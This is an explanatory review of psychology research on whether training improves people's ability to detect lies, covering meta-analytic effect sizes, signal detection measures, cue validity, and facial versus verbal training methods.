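# Effects of training people to detect deception

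## How is skill at detecting lies measured, and how good are untrained people?

Deception-detection training aims to help people tell lies from true statements by watching and listening, without a polygraph or other instruments. Examples include a page of written tips that students read before an experiment and a two-week course for airport security agents. Psychologists have compared trained people with untrained control groups since the early 1980s. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) found a small to medium average gain in accuracy across 30 such studies.

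*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) mentions several groups who might use skill at detecting lies, including police officers interviewing a suspect, courts weighing a witness's testimony, and guards looking for someone in a queue who means harm. American courts already rely on unaided judgement. They exclude lie-detection machines and deception experts, and instruct jurors to consider a witness's demeanour on the stand (Bond and DePaulo, 2006, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*). *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) describes a commercial market that includes books by former CIA agents, online quizzes and workshops, and seminars by John E. Reid and Associates, which teaches lie detection and interrogation to thousands of American law enforcement professionals a year. Testing whether such training works requires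 a way to score people's judgements and a measure of how well they do without training.

### The standard experiment

Researchers first need statements they know to be true or false. They recruit senders, usually college students, and ask them to lie or tell the truth about an opinion, an event they witnessed or, in more elaborate versions, a mock crime. They film the senders. A second group, the judges, watches the recordings and marks each statement as a truth or a lie.

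In the typical study that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, 41 judges saw 16 statements, each from a different stranger, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. Training studies use slightly more statements, about twenty on average. In the review, 343 of the 384 groups of judges saw exactly as many lies as truths, so a judge who guessed at random would get half of them right on average.

Most of these judges could not question the sender or check a fact, and they had rarely seen the sender before. Only about 12% of the groups of judges had any special incentive to do well, and more than half watched senders who had no particular reason to care whether anyone believed them. The experiment therefore measures only how well people can read a stranger from a short clip.

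### The untrained baseline

Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 documents, dated from 1941 to 2005, with a total of 24,483 judges. They excluded all studies in which judges received training or technical aids, so their averages are the standard baseline for training research. Untrained judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Average accuracy varies little between groups. Half of the 292 groups that made simple truth-or-lie choices averaged between 50% and 58%, and fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but small samples produce extreme averages by chance. After allowing for this, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the true averages of different studies vary with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. Professional lie-catchers, who made up 12% of the groups, do about as well as everyone else.

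The 54% is an average of two rates. Judges correctly identified 47% of lies (lie accuracy) and 61% of truths (truth accuracy). Untrained people tend to believe what they hear, which researchers call truth bias, so they miss more lies but correctly accept more truths.

The 54% accuracy figure depends on the laboratory's even mix of lies and truths, so it doesn't carry over directly to settings with a different mix. Suppose only one statement in ten is a lie, and judges keep the same lie and truth accuracy. Their overall accuracy rises to about 60% (0.1 × 47% + 0.9 × 61%), although their skill has not changed. Someone who believed every statement would score 90%. If nine statements in ten were lies, the same judges would drop to 48%. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data on the "veracity effect", the gap between truth accuracy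 and lie accuracy, and considers the consequences of routinely testing people on a 50–50 mix.

### Separating skill from suspicion

A judge can catch more lies by getting better at telling lies from truths, or by saying "lie" more often. The second needs no skill and leads to more accusations against honest people. Signal detection theory, a set of methods for analysing yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty, measures the two separately.

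A hit is a lie that the judge calls a lie, and a false alarm is a truth that the judge calls a lie. The hit rate, H, is the same as lie accuracy, and the false-alarm rate, F, is 100% minus truth accuracy. One model assumes that every statement gives the judge an impression of how deceptive it seems. These impressions form one bell curve for truths and another of the same width for lies. If the judge has any skill, the curve for lies sits a little further towards "deceptive". The judge picks a threshold and calls everything above it a lie.

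Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell lies from truths at all. A positive c means the judge leans towards answering "truth", and a negative c means the judge leans towards "lie".

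For untrained people, H is 0.47 and F is 0.39. The corresponding z values are −0.075 and −0.279, so d′ is about 0.20 and c is about 0.18. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each of 207 groups of judges and got similar results, with a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. By comparison, an unbiased judge who gets 75% right has a d′ of 1.35.

The next table shows what happens if the average untrained judge moves the threshold and learns nothing.

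| Leaning of the judge | Lie accuracy (H) | False alarms (F) | Truth accuracy | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "truth" (untrained baseline) | 47% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| None | 54% | 46% | 54% | 54% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Towards "lie" | 61% | 53% | 47% | 54% | 0.20 | −0.18 |

Lie accuracy rises by 14 points from the first row to the last. A course provider who tested graduates only on lies could advertise that as a large improvement, even though the same graduates would wrongly accuse more than half of the honest senders.

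Even without training, the groups in Bond and DePaulo's data that caught more lies tended to misjudge more truths (the correlation between lie accuracy and truth accuracy was −0.53). How often a group answered "truth" had practically no relation to its overall accuracy. Bond and DePaulo concluded that studies differ mostly in how suspicious the judges are. The same analysis is reassuring for older research, because percentage correct and d′ ranked the groups almost identically, with a correlation of 0.988. Overall accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths is therefore a decent measure of skill, but lie accuracy alone is not.

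### What an effect size says

Training studies usually report their results as an effect size, written d, or g after a small correction for sample size. It is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If trained judges average 58% correct and untrained judges 54%, and individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, then d is 0.4. (Despite the similar symbol, this is a different quantity from d′, which compares lies with truths as a judge perceives them.)

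Bond and DePaulo used benchmarks from a survey of 474 research literatures in social psychology, in which an effect size of 0.20 counts as small, 0.40 as medium and 0.60 as large. Untrained people's ability to tell lies from truths, which yields 54% correct, has an effect size of about 0.39, larger than roughly 60% of the effects in that survey. The effect size is medium because judges differ little from one another, so a small difference is divided by a small spread. Bond and DePaulo take the effect size as a reason not to dismiss the ability. For an officer judging one suspect, the percentage is surely more useful.

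The number of statements in the test also affects the result. For a judge with a true accuracy of 54%, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with twenty statements and about 5 with a hundred. If chance were the only source of variation, the same 4-point gain would produce a d of 0.36 in the shorter test and 0.80 in the longer one. It is therefore safest to read effect sizes from different training studies alongside the raw percentages.

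### Why training has little to work with

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) sets out two explanations that researchers have proposed for why people are so poor at detecting lies. Judges may rely on the wrong cues, or there may be too few valid cues to rely on. The difference matters for training because teaching can correct mistaken beliefs about how liars behave, but it can't add cues that a recording lacks.

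People all over the world mistakenly think that liars avoid eye contact and act nervously, but the cues researchers have studied are also weak. The largest collection of evidence is a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which covered 88 cues and impressions in 120 samples. Levine tabulates the 26 that had been studied at least ten times, using d to compare lies with truths. A positive d means that the cue is stronger in lies. Eye contact had a d of +0.01, smiling 0.00 and posture shifts +0.05. Vocal pitch was +0.21, so liars speak in a slightly higher voice on average, and the number of details was −0.30, so lies contain somewhat fewer details. Only eight of the 26 differed reliably between lies and truths, and none went beyond 0.30 in either direction.

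If cues follow bell curves, we can calculate how much such numbers help in telling lies from truths. If one lie and one truth are picked at random, the lie will have the higher pitch about 56% of the time. A judge who measured the number of details perfectly, ignored everything else and chose the best possible cut-off would classify about 56% of statements correctly, two percentage points better than untrained people.

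Any faint cues to deception seem to come mostly from what people say and how they say it. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges who saw silent video got 50.5% right, barely better than guessing, while judges with sound and picture got 54%. In experiments that directly compared written transcripts with silent video, people did better with the transcripts.

Even the small cue effects may be overestimates. In 1981 an early meta-analysis put the effect for vocal pitch at 2.26, a very large difference; by 2003 the estimate had fallen to 0.21. Levine shows that cues generally look weaker the more often researchers have studied them. Luke, in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), offers an explanation. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large. If journals then favour significant results, the published average will be too high, and it can be well above zero even for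 a cue that has no effect. Luke simulated literatures of this kind and compared them with the real one. He concludes that the existing studies contain too little information for anyone to determine whether any given cue effect is real or a false positive.

A later meta-analysis, published by Hartwig and Bond in 2014 and also reported by Levine, seems to contradict all this. It found that when a statistical formula combines all the cues measured within a single study, it classifies 68% of statements correctly on average, far more than human judges do. But such formulas are fitted to the same statements they then classify, and the useful cue changes from one study to the next. In one set of recordings with two senders, four of eight cues differed between lies and truths, with effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.35, and all four differed in the opposite direction to the one earlier research predicted.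 The two senders differed from each other on seven of the eight cues, with effect sizes of 0.41 to 2.72. Levine isn't neutral, because he has a rival theory in which cues play no part in accurate lie detection. Still, his objection is hard to dismiss, because a course has to choose its cues before students judge any liars, whereas the formulas that averaged 68% were fitted to statements already known to be lies or truths.

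### Three ways to test a course

Researchers have used three designs to find out whether training helps, and they differ in what they can rule out.

The most common design is a post-test with a control group. One group takes the training, another does not, and both then judge the same statements once. Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues used this design in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool* to evaluate a program that teaches people to recognise very brief facial expressions. They randomly assigned 90 people to the program, to bogus training or to no training, and each person then judged five videos. Without a test beforehand, nobody can check that the groups started out equal, so the design relies entirely on random assignment. The bogus training helps separate the effect of the program's content from the effect of sitting through any lesson, which may make people try harder or become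 more suspicious. Five videos per person is very few, because each score can then change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

In a before-and-after study without a control group, the same people take a test, receive the training and take another test. This shows whether their scores changed, but not why. The participants may have improved through practice, or the second set of statements may have been easier.

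A before-and-after study with a control group tests both groups twice and compares their changes. If the trained group's accuracy rises from 53% to 60% and the control group's from 54% to 57%, the estimated training effect is 4 points, the trained group's 7-point gain minus the control group's 3-point gain. This design is the most informative of the three because it corrects for practice and for unequal starting points. However, the first test may itself alert people to lies or to particular cues, so the training may affect them differently from ordinary trainees. The design also needs a bogus-training group as much as the simple post-test does.

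None of the designs removes a problem that Brennen and Magnussen raise about judging many statements in a row. Someone who has learned that lies tend to be shorter can work out during a test what counts as short in that set, and adjust. A police officer with one statement from one suspect has nothing to compare it with. Brennen and Magnussen suggest collecting only one judgement from each trained person, or reanalysing existing studies using only each person's first judgement after training. They think this might well lower the estimates.

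## How much does training improve accuracy on average?

Trained judges get about 58% of statements right, compared with 54% for untrained ones. These figures come from meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give larger studies more weight. In 2018, Levine counted three meta-analyses of training in deception detection, and none seems to have appeared since. All three found that training helps on average, but their estimates of the improvement differ, mostly because each included a different set of studies.

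### Three meta-analyses

Frank and Feeley published the first meta-analysis in 2003. They pooled 20 comparisons between trained and untrained groups, from 11 published studies, and found an average correlation of r = 0.20 between training and accuracy. This corresponds to an effect size of d = 0.41. In 2012, Driskell pooled 30 comparisons from 16 published studies and found a larger average effect, d = 0.50.

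Hauch and colleagues (2016) found an average effect of only g = 0.331 across 30 studies with 3,614 participants. They searched harder for unpublished work and included eight such studies, including master's theses, a doctoral dissertation and conference presentations. Their last search was in February 2011, so even the newest average leaves out the past fifteen years of research.

Hauch and colleagues give two main reasons why the earlier averages were higher. One is that many studies compare several courses with a single untrained group. If the untrained group in a study of three courses happens to do badly, all three courses look effective because of the same chance result, and the earlier meta-analyses counted this as three independent successes. Hauch and colleagues averaged such comparisons so that each study counted once.

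The criticism is fair, but counting control groups several times probably explains little of the drop. Repeated counting makes an average look more certain than it is, but doesn't necessarily make it larger. When Driskell merged the comparisons into one result per study, the average rose slightly, to 0.54.

The other reason, which accounts for most of the drop, is that Driskell's analysis lacked 13 relevant studies that Hauch and colleagues found. Those studies had an average effect of d = 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The reported averages and margins of error imply that the other 17 studies in the 2016 analysis averaged about 0.45, not far below Driskell's 0.50.

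Journals' preference for positive results does not seem to explain this. Driskell used only published work, but the eight unpublished studies average 0.202, well above the 0.08 average of the 13 studies that Driskell lacked. If all eight are among those 13, the other five, which were published, must have averaged below zero. Some of the five may have come out too late to be included, since the newest study in Driskell's analysis dates from 2006.

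### The gain in percentage points

The 2016 meta-analysis gives the gain only in standard deviations. The conversion below is a rough calculation, not a published result.

Judges in these studies saw about 20 statements each. With that many statements, chance alone gives accuracy scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points (√(0.54 × 0.46 / 20) ≈ 0.11). An effect of 0.331 standard deviations is then a little under 4 percentage points (0.331 × 11).

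The calculation above treats nearly all the differences between judges' scores as luck, and there is good evidence for this. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2021) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 people judged one another's answers to short personal questions, making about 390 judgements each. The standard deviation of accuracy between judges was only 3 percentage points, and chance would produce 2.5 even if all the judges were equally good. Including the small real differences in the calculation barely changes the result.

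Another check uses Bond and DePaulo's figures for untrained people, whose 54% accuracy was about 0.4 standard deviations above guessing (50%). That makes one standard deviation about 10 percentage points and the training gain a little over 3 points.

Published summaries give similar numbers. Docan-Morgan (2007), in *Training Law Enforcement Officers to Detect Deception*, describes Frank and Feeley's result as a 4% gain in accuracy. Levine reports the same result as a rise from 54% to 58%, and puts the gain across the literature at "4% or 5%". All of these gains are in percentage points. The agreement supports the conversion, but it isn't fully independent evidence about training because the meta-analyses share many studies.

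Levine compares the gain to getting 12 of 20 statements right instead of 11, and calls it "not particularly impressive". Over 100 statements, a trained judge would make about 42 mistakes and an untrained judge 46. On the same 20-statement test, a randomly chosen trained judge would score higher than a randomly chosen untrained judge only about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. For a judge with no bias toward answering "true" or "false", discrimination (d′) would rise from 0.20 to 0.40, which is a doubling only because 0.20 is so close to zero.

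### Lies and truths separately

Only 11 of the 30 studies, with 1,274 judges, reported accuracy for lies and truths separately. In these studies, training improved accuracy on lies by g = 0.422. The effect on truths was g = 0.060, with a confidence interval from −0.063 to 0.184, so it may well be zero. If each judge saw ten lies and ten truths, these effects amount to about 7 percentage points for lies and 1 for truths.

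Levine reports that, in the earlier research, training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55% but lowered accuracy on truths from 58% to 56%. On an even mix of lies and truths, that is an overall gain of 2 points, not 4. The gain is smaller probably because only some of the studies reported separate rates for lies and truths, and those studies found smaller gains.

Levine thinks this evidence may mean that training "merely makes judges more cynical". The percentages suggest that judges became more suspicious but also slightly better at telling lies from truths. Signal detection formulas give a small rise in discrimination (d′), from 0.18 to 0.28, and a fall in response bias (c), from 0.11 to 0.01, which means the judges lost nearly all of their leaning towards answering "truth".

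These averages don't show how much a typical course increases suspicion and how much it improves discrimination. Suspicion lowers truth accuracy and better discrimination raises it, so a course that did both could leave truth accuracy unchanged. But combining very different courses could produce the same average. If one course only made people suspicious and another taught them to recognise honest statements, truth accuracy would fall after the first and rise after the second, and the average could show no change even though both courses had an effect.

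The results of the 11 studies were very mixed. Truth accuracy rose significantly in six and fell significantly in three. It rose by 0.784 on average in the four studies that taught signs of honesty, but barely changed (−0.050) in the six that taught signs of lying. Hauch and colleagues wanted to test directly whether training changed how often people answered "lie", but most studies had not reported the necessary numbers.

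### How much the results vary

The effects on overall accuracy range from −0.67 to 1.42. In ten of the 30 studies the trained group did worse than the control group, and in two of those the difference was statistically significant. The worst result came from Kassin and Fong, who in 1999 taught students the cues in a popular police interrogation manual.

Results from small studies always vary somewhat by chance, and the I² statistic estimates how much of the variation between results goes beyond that. Hauch and colleagues treat 75% as large. Here it is almost 80%, so the average doesn't describe any particular course very well.

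We estimate from their figures that the true effects of the courses have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4, after removing variation due to chance. This is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one course in five makes people worse at detecting lies.

This also makes the average less certain than it looks. The published margin of error, from 0.262 to 0.400, was calculated by assuming that every study estimates the same underlying effect, which is clearly untrue. Hauch and colleagues write that a model without this assumption led to comparable conclusions, but allowing for real differences between courses roughly doubles the margin. The average gain could plausibly be about 2 to 5 percentage points.

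### Unpublished studies

The 22 published studies have an average effect of 0.371, compared with 0.202 for the eight unpublished ones. The difference is barely statistically significant. It suggests that studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, as do two other statistical tests.

The published and unpublished studies also tested different kinds of courses, but this doesn't explain the gap in their results. Courses on recognising honest statements are common among the unpublished studies, while only one published study tested one. All of these courses taught verbal content cues, which give the best results on average, so the unpublished studies should have had better results than the published ones, not worse.

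Hauch and colleagues tried to correct for missing studies using trim and fill. When small studies with weak results seem to be missing, this method estimates how many and adds artificial ones to balance the strong results. The correction lowered the average only slightly, from 0.331 to 0.312. Trim and fill is less reliable when true effects vary this much, so the small change is only modestly reassuring. The method also can't correct for published studies that a search missed, which was part of the problem with the 2012 estimate.

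The table converts the main estimates into percentage points, assuming 20 statements per judge.

| Studies included | Average effect size | Approximate change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.331 | +3.7 points |
| All 30, after trim and fill | 0.312 | +3.5 points |
| 22 published | 0.371 | +4.1 points |
| 8 unpublished | 0.202 | +2.2 points |

### Results from other study designs

All 30 studies tested people once, after training, and compared them with an untrained group. Hauch and colleagues analysed the other two designs separately because effect sizes from different designs are not strictly comparable.

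Two studies, both of a computer program called Agent99 Trainer, tested people before and after training without a control group. The average improvement, weighted by sample size, was 0.69. Six studies, with 647 people in total, tested a trained group and a control group before and after. The trained groups improved by only 0.18 more than the controls, or about 2 percentage points. This figure has no margin of error because none of the studies reported the correlation between people's first and second scores. Individual results ranged from −1.11 to 1.16.

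Only six studies used this design, which is too few to replace the main estimate. But it is the most informative of the three designs and gives the smallest average effect, so the estimate of 4 points may be somewhat too high.

A study of FBI training shows how much a control group matters. *Positive Effects in Detecting Lies from Training to Recognize Behavioral Anomalies* (Matsumoto, Hwang and colleagues, 2012) followed 56 police leaders, mostly American, at the FBI National Academy. Over ten weeks, the officers took two courses at once, one on analysing statements and one on nonverbal behaviour, each with 22 two-hour sessions. Before and after the training, they judged short videos of people who were lying or telling the truth about a theft or an opinion. Their accuracy rose from 51% to 62%, a gain of 11 points compared with the usual 4.

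The researchers used two sets of ten videos and varied which set came first, so an easier second test doesn't explain the improvement. But no untrained officers took both tests, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from practice. The officers' scores were also unusually low before training. Untrained undergraduates had averaged 56% on one set of videos and 58% on the other, so the officers finished only about 5 points ahead of them. Two of the four authors, Matsumoto and Hwang, also work for Humintell, which sells this kind of training.

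Untrained people can improve between tests. In *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, Stanley and Webster (2019) randomly assigned about 150 older adults to training on facial cues, training on verbal cues, or a control group. The control group became more accurate from the first test to the second. The group trained on facial cues became less accurate, even though its members had learned to recognise the cues. Without a control group, the researchers would not have seen that untrained people improved over the same period.

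### Could better training do much better?

Some researchers think the average reflects poor courses and unrealistic tests more than the limits of training. Frank and Feeley argued that existing studies might underestimate what training can do, because the liars in them had too little at stake. Docan-Morgan examined 15 studies and criticised the teaching, noting that none had formally assessed what the trainees needed to learn. In one experiment the lesson was a five-minute videotaped lecture, and in another it was a 15-minute video followed by ten minutes of reading. Several studies by deTurck taught cues drawn from just one of his earlier experiments.

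A review chapter, *Training for Individual Differences in Lie Detection Accuracy* (2008), found "several encouraging results" in studies with more rigorous methods. According to Matsumoto and colleagues, it covered nine further studies with 16 trained groups, and the gains were much larger than in Frank and Feeley's analysis. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the average fell when Hauch and colleagues later searched much more widely and included unpublished work.

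The effect of training did not differ significantly with how motivated senders were to lie well. The average effect was 0.354 in studies that gave senders no special motivation, 0.266 in studies with modest incentives such as small cash prizes, and 0.510 in studies with highly motivated senders. But only four studies, with 241 participants, had highly motivated senders, so these results don't rule out that training works better on serious lies.

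The judges were students in 86% of the studies and police or parole officers in only about 10%. Only four studies gave judges an incentive to do well. Hauch and colleagues note that every study was a laboratory experiment, because researchers can rarely be certain who is lying in a real investigation. But at least one (Blair, 2009) used interviews with suspects in actual theft cases.

Identifying the better courses from the existing data is also difficult, because features of the studies tend to occur together. For example, every study that aimed to help people recognise the truth taught verbal content cues, and all four studies by Sporer's research group were of this kind. If such a course works well, the reason could be its cues, its focus on truth, or the recordings and methods of the researchers who tested it. Hauch and colleagues considered a statistical method that might have separated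 these influences, but decided that 30 studies were too few for it.

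## Does it matter what people are taught?

Courses that teach people to judge the content of a statement raise accuracy about twice as much as courses on body language and voice. Hauch and colleagues sorted their 30 studies by what the course taught. The last column of the table converts their averages into percentage points with the same rough method as before, assuming 20 statements per judge.

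| What the course taught | Studies | Judges | Average effect size (95% confidence interval) | Approximate change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal content cues | 7 | 683 | 0.653 (0.471 to 0.835) | +7 points |
| A combination of types | 9 | 887 | 0.336 (0.201 to 0.470) | +4 points |
| Nonverbal and vocal cues | 10 | 1,351 | 0.276 (0.170 to 0.382) | +3 points |
| Feedback alone | 4 | 693 | 0.189 (0.022 to 0.357) | +2 points |

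"Feedback alone" means that judges hear after each answer whether they were right, and learn nothing about cues.

A second analysis compared each type of lesson with its own control groups. Lessons on visible behaviour alone averaged 0.282, and lessons on the voice alone averaged 0.033, which is close to zero. Lessons on verbal content averaged 0.517 across ten comparisons, lower than in the table, with results from −0.429 to 1.165. Excluding two outliers would raise that average to 0.733, but 0.517 is the safer figure because one of the outliers is the lowest result, −0.429.

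Verbal content may not explain all of the benefit, because every course that focused on recognising the truth also taught verbal cues. Two of the seven verbal courses focused on catching lies instead. Judging by the numbers of studies and judges, these are the same two that used highly motivated senders. They averaged 0.895, compared with 0.590 for the other five, so verbal cues seem to help even without a focus on truth. But this is based on only 181 judges, and the senders in those two studies also had more at stake.

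Courses focused on truth did more than make people trusting, because they raised accuracy on lies by 0.246 in addition to their large gain on truths. The margin of error around the 0.246 extends almost to zero, however. Courses focused on lies raised accuracy on lies by 0.550.

### Length and format

Only 14 of the 30 studies reported how long the lesson took. Lessons of 5 to 20 minutes had no effect (−0.030 on average, in four studies). The average effect was 0.391 for lessons of 21 to 60 minutes and 0.491 for lessons of one to three hours. Just three studies, with 201 judges, used the longest lessons, which is too few to tell whether the extra time helped.

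The format of the training made a large difference. People who only heard a lecture or watched a video did not improve (−0.067, in seven studies). Written instructions had an average effect of 0.470, and written instructions with a lecture or video averaged 0.443. Hauch and colleagues suggest that written instructions help because readers can work at their own pace and go back to what they didn't understand. The effects of length and format may partly overlap, since some of the shortest lessons were videos, like the five-minute lecture that Docan-Morgan criticised.

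Practice examples, a live trainer and smaller groups made no reliable difference. Courses had a larger effect when judges knew beforehand what share of the statements were lies (0.446, compared with 0.221 when they didn't). Experimenters can easily give judges this information, but detectives usually don't have it.

### The ceiling set by the cues

No course can get more out of a cue than the cue contains. Suppose a judge could measure a cue perfectly, and its values followed two bell curves of equal width, one for lies and one for truths, with their peaks d standard deviations apart. The best cut-off is halfway between the peaks, at a distance of d/2 from each. The share of statements on the correct side of it is

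best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d = 0.3, about the average for the number of details, Φ(0.15) is 0.56, which is the source of the 56% limit given earlier. Most cues are much weaker. The median effect in the 2003 collection of 88 cues was only 0.10, according to Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. That allows 52%.

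Combining cues raises the ceiling, but slowly. If the cues are independent of one another, their joint effect is

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

Four uncorrelated cues with a d of 0.3 each give a combined D of 0.6 and a best possible accuracy of 62%. Reaching 75% would take about 20 such cues. Real cues overlap, though, because someone who gives more details will probably also mention more conversations and mishaps. If every pair of cues had a correlation of 0.3, four cues would allow at most 59% accuracy, and adding more like them could not raise it above 61%.

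These figures assume that the judge weights the cues optimally. A judge who gives equal weight to one cue with a d of 0.3 and three useless ones is right 53% of the time, less often than with the one cue alone. Hauch and colleagues found that some courses told students to look for more of a behaviour that liars show less of. In a 2007 meta-analysis, for example, liars moved their hands and fingers less than truth tellers (d = −0.38), so students who look for restless hands will tend to pick out honest people.

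The ceiling on accuracy helps explain why verbal courses do best. In the 2003 collection, truth tellers gave more details than liars (0.30), corrected themselves more often (0.29), told more logically structured stories (0.25) and admitted more often that they couldn't remember something (0.42). If these four cues were independent, a judge who used them perfectly could reach 63% accuracy. Verbal courses bring the average judge to about 61%. Students are unlikely to get that close to the limit after an hour's lesson, so the recordings in the training studies probably contained stronger cues than usual, or the measured gains are too large.

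### Training people to read faces

The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that liars give themselves away through emotions they fail to hide. The best-known signs are micro-expressions, which cover the whole face and last less than half a second. A liar might briefly show fear of getting caught or pleasure at fooling someone ("duping delight"). On this theory, people are poor at detecting lies because they miss such signals, but they can learn to see them. Ekman's company sells a course for this purpose, the Micro Expression Training Tool (METT). Humintell, where Matsumoto and Hwang work, is a competitor.

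There are three arguments for such courses. The first is that the cues exist. In a 1997 study by Frank and Ekman that Stanley and Webster describe, signs of fear or disgust were enough to identify 90% of the lies. The second is that earlier experiments tested poor courses. Matsumoto and colleagues point out that most of the studies in the first meta-analysis trained people for less than an hour or taught unsubstantiated behaviours. The third is that students who lie in a laboratory have little to fear, so they may have no emotion to leak.

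The meta-analysis gives the third argument some support. Courses on nonverbal and vocal cues had no effect when senders had no special reason to lie well (0.011, in five studies), but a moderate effect when senders had a modest incentive (0.451, in four studies). However, these were different courses tested on different recordings. The only such course tested on highly motivated senders made its 20 participants do worse (−0.358), but 20 people are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

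Matsumoto and Hwang's FBI study combined verbal and nonverbal training and had no control group, so it can't establish whether it matters what people are taught. Randomised experiments on facial training are more informative, and their results are discouraging.

Jordan and colleagues tested 90 people and found that those who took METT judged statements no better than those given bogus training or none. Overall accuracy was slightly below chance. Each person judged five videos, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it should have detected a large one.

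*Veracity judgement, not accuracy* (Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues, 2020) also compared emotion-recognition training with bogus training and no training. The lies were about experiences or feelings, and only some were emotional. Training made no difference with any of these lies, including the emotional ones, where the theory predicts the largest benefit. In a separate study of 41 people, those better at recognising brief or partial expressions were no better at detecting lies, but the sample was large enough to detect only a fairly strong relationship (a correlation of about 0.4).

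Zloteanu and colleagues distinguish two claims that Ekman's approach tends to merge: that emotional cues to lying exist, and that people can use them to judge honesty. Someone may recognise fear on a face without knowing whether it is the fear of a liar or of an honest person under suspicion. People are also poor at telling real expressions from faked ones, and getting better at spotting emotions solves neither problem.

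Stanley and Webster's experiment with about 150 older adults produced the worst result. After a METT course of about 75 minutes, one group improved from 39% to 52% correct at naming brief expressions. The group then judged new videos, and its accuracy at detecting lies fell from 63.7% to 52.1%, while the untrained control group's rose from 50.8% to 57.6%. A lack of cues doesn't easily explain the failure, because the researchers had checked the videos with facial-analysis software and scored only those that contained suitable cues.

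The drop of nearly 12 points probably exaggerates the harm. Despite random assignment, the facial group started out well ahead of the other two, which each scored 51–55%. Some of that lead was surely luck, which wouldn't carry over to a second test. On the final test alone, the facial group scored 5.5 points below the control group, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The analysis also left out 12 of the 51 people in the facial group because they hadn't improved at recognising expressions, so it may have compared the more successful learners with everyone in the control group. The experiment is decent evidence that the course didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

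### Training people to judge what is said

The best-known system of verbal cues is criteria-based content analysis. It is based on the idea that a statement from a real memory differs in quality from an invented one. In 1989, Steller and Köhnken published a list of 19 criteria, including a logical structure, many details, reported conversation, unexpected complications, spontaneous corrections and admitted gaps in memory. All 19 are signs of truth, so an assessor who finds few of them has reason to doubt the statement.

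In 1992, Landry and Brigham tested a shortened list of 14 criteria, leaving out those that applied only to children's testimony or were hard to understand. Stanley and Webster report that trained judges got 55% right and untrained judges 47%. The 8-point difference is large mainly because the untrained judges did unusually badly. In other experiments, untrained people average 54%, about the same as the trained judges here.

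Stanley and Webster taught another group of their older adults the same 14 criteria and some further verbal cues. The group learned the material well but became no better at detecting lies. Their accuracy at sorting statements by criterion rose from 46% to 78%, a much larger improvement than the facial group made. Afterwards they said they relied more on details and less on eye movements, as the course intended.

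*Veracity Judgments Based on Complications* (2024), an experiment at the University of Portsmouth, shows where training can fall short. The researchers taught a single cue, complications, which they define as anything that makes a situation more difficult than necessary, such as dropping one's lunch or queuing to buy another. An earlier meta-analysis had found more complications in true accounts than in false ones. Of the 87 participants, 38 received a definition, background information and examples, then practised on 12 transcripts with an answer key. In a short test afterwards, they found 67% of the complications.

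All participants then judged ten interview transcripts about a memorable event, such as a trip abroad. The trained group now found only 29% of the complications and was no better than the untrained group at telling lies from truths. Average discrimination (d′) across the experiment was zero. Even so, the trained participants believed that they understood the cue and that it had made them more accurate.

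Poor recognition of the cue is only part of the explanation. Both groups marked more complications in the true transcripts than in the false ones, so they noticed the cue to some extent, but their verdicts did not reflect it. They had no rule for turning what they marked into a judgement. The course did not specify how many complications an honest story about a holiday should contain, and they could highlight and use any other details they liked.

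Verschuere and colleagues mention a similar case, in which people scored each statement on 11 cues before judging it. They correctly rated the true statements as richer in detail, but their final judgements were still at chance.

### Using only the best cue

Verschuere and colleagues tell people to judge how detailed a statement is and ignore everything else. They call this method "use the best" and tested it in nine studies. Some existing systems are much more complex, including one that has 52 cues and takes three weeks to learn.

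The statements in the first three studies came from Dutch students who described what they had been doing on campus for the past 15 minutes. Half of them had just stolen an exam paper in a mock crime and were inventing an innocent story. Some judges rated how truthful each statement seemed. Others rated only how detailed it was, or how easily someone could verify it, and were told nothing about lying.

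In the second and third studies, which had 338 judges in total, truthfulness ratings were almost the same for truths and lies (averaging 27 and 25 on a scale from −100 to +100). Detail ratings averaged 37 for truths and 15 for lies. The researchers averaged the ratings of each statement, found the cut-off that best separated truths from lies in one study, and used it to classify the statements in the other. They classified 65–67% of statements correctly using detail ratings, but only 50–52% using truthfulness ratings. Because these figures are based on several people's combined ratings, they don't show how well one person would do.

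In a later study that came closer to practical use, four interviewers questioned 44 people in person, rated the detail of each account from 0 to 10, and treated any score of six or more as the truth. They were right about 91% of the truth tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. The study had no comparison group of interviewers without the rule, so the size of the improvement is unknown. In another study, people rated how much the speaker looked away, and those ratings barely separated lies from truths, so a simple method evidently needs a good cue.

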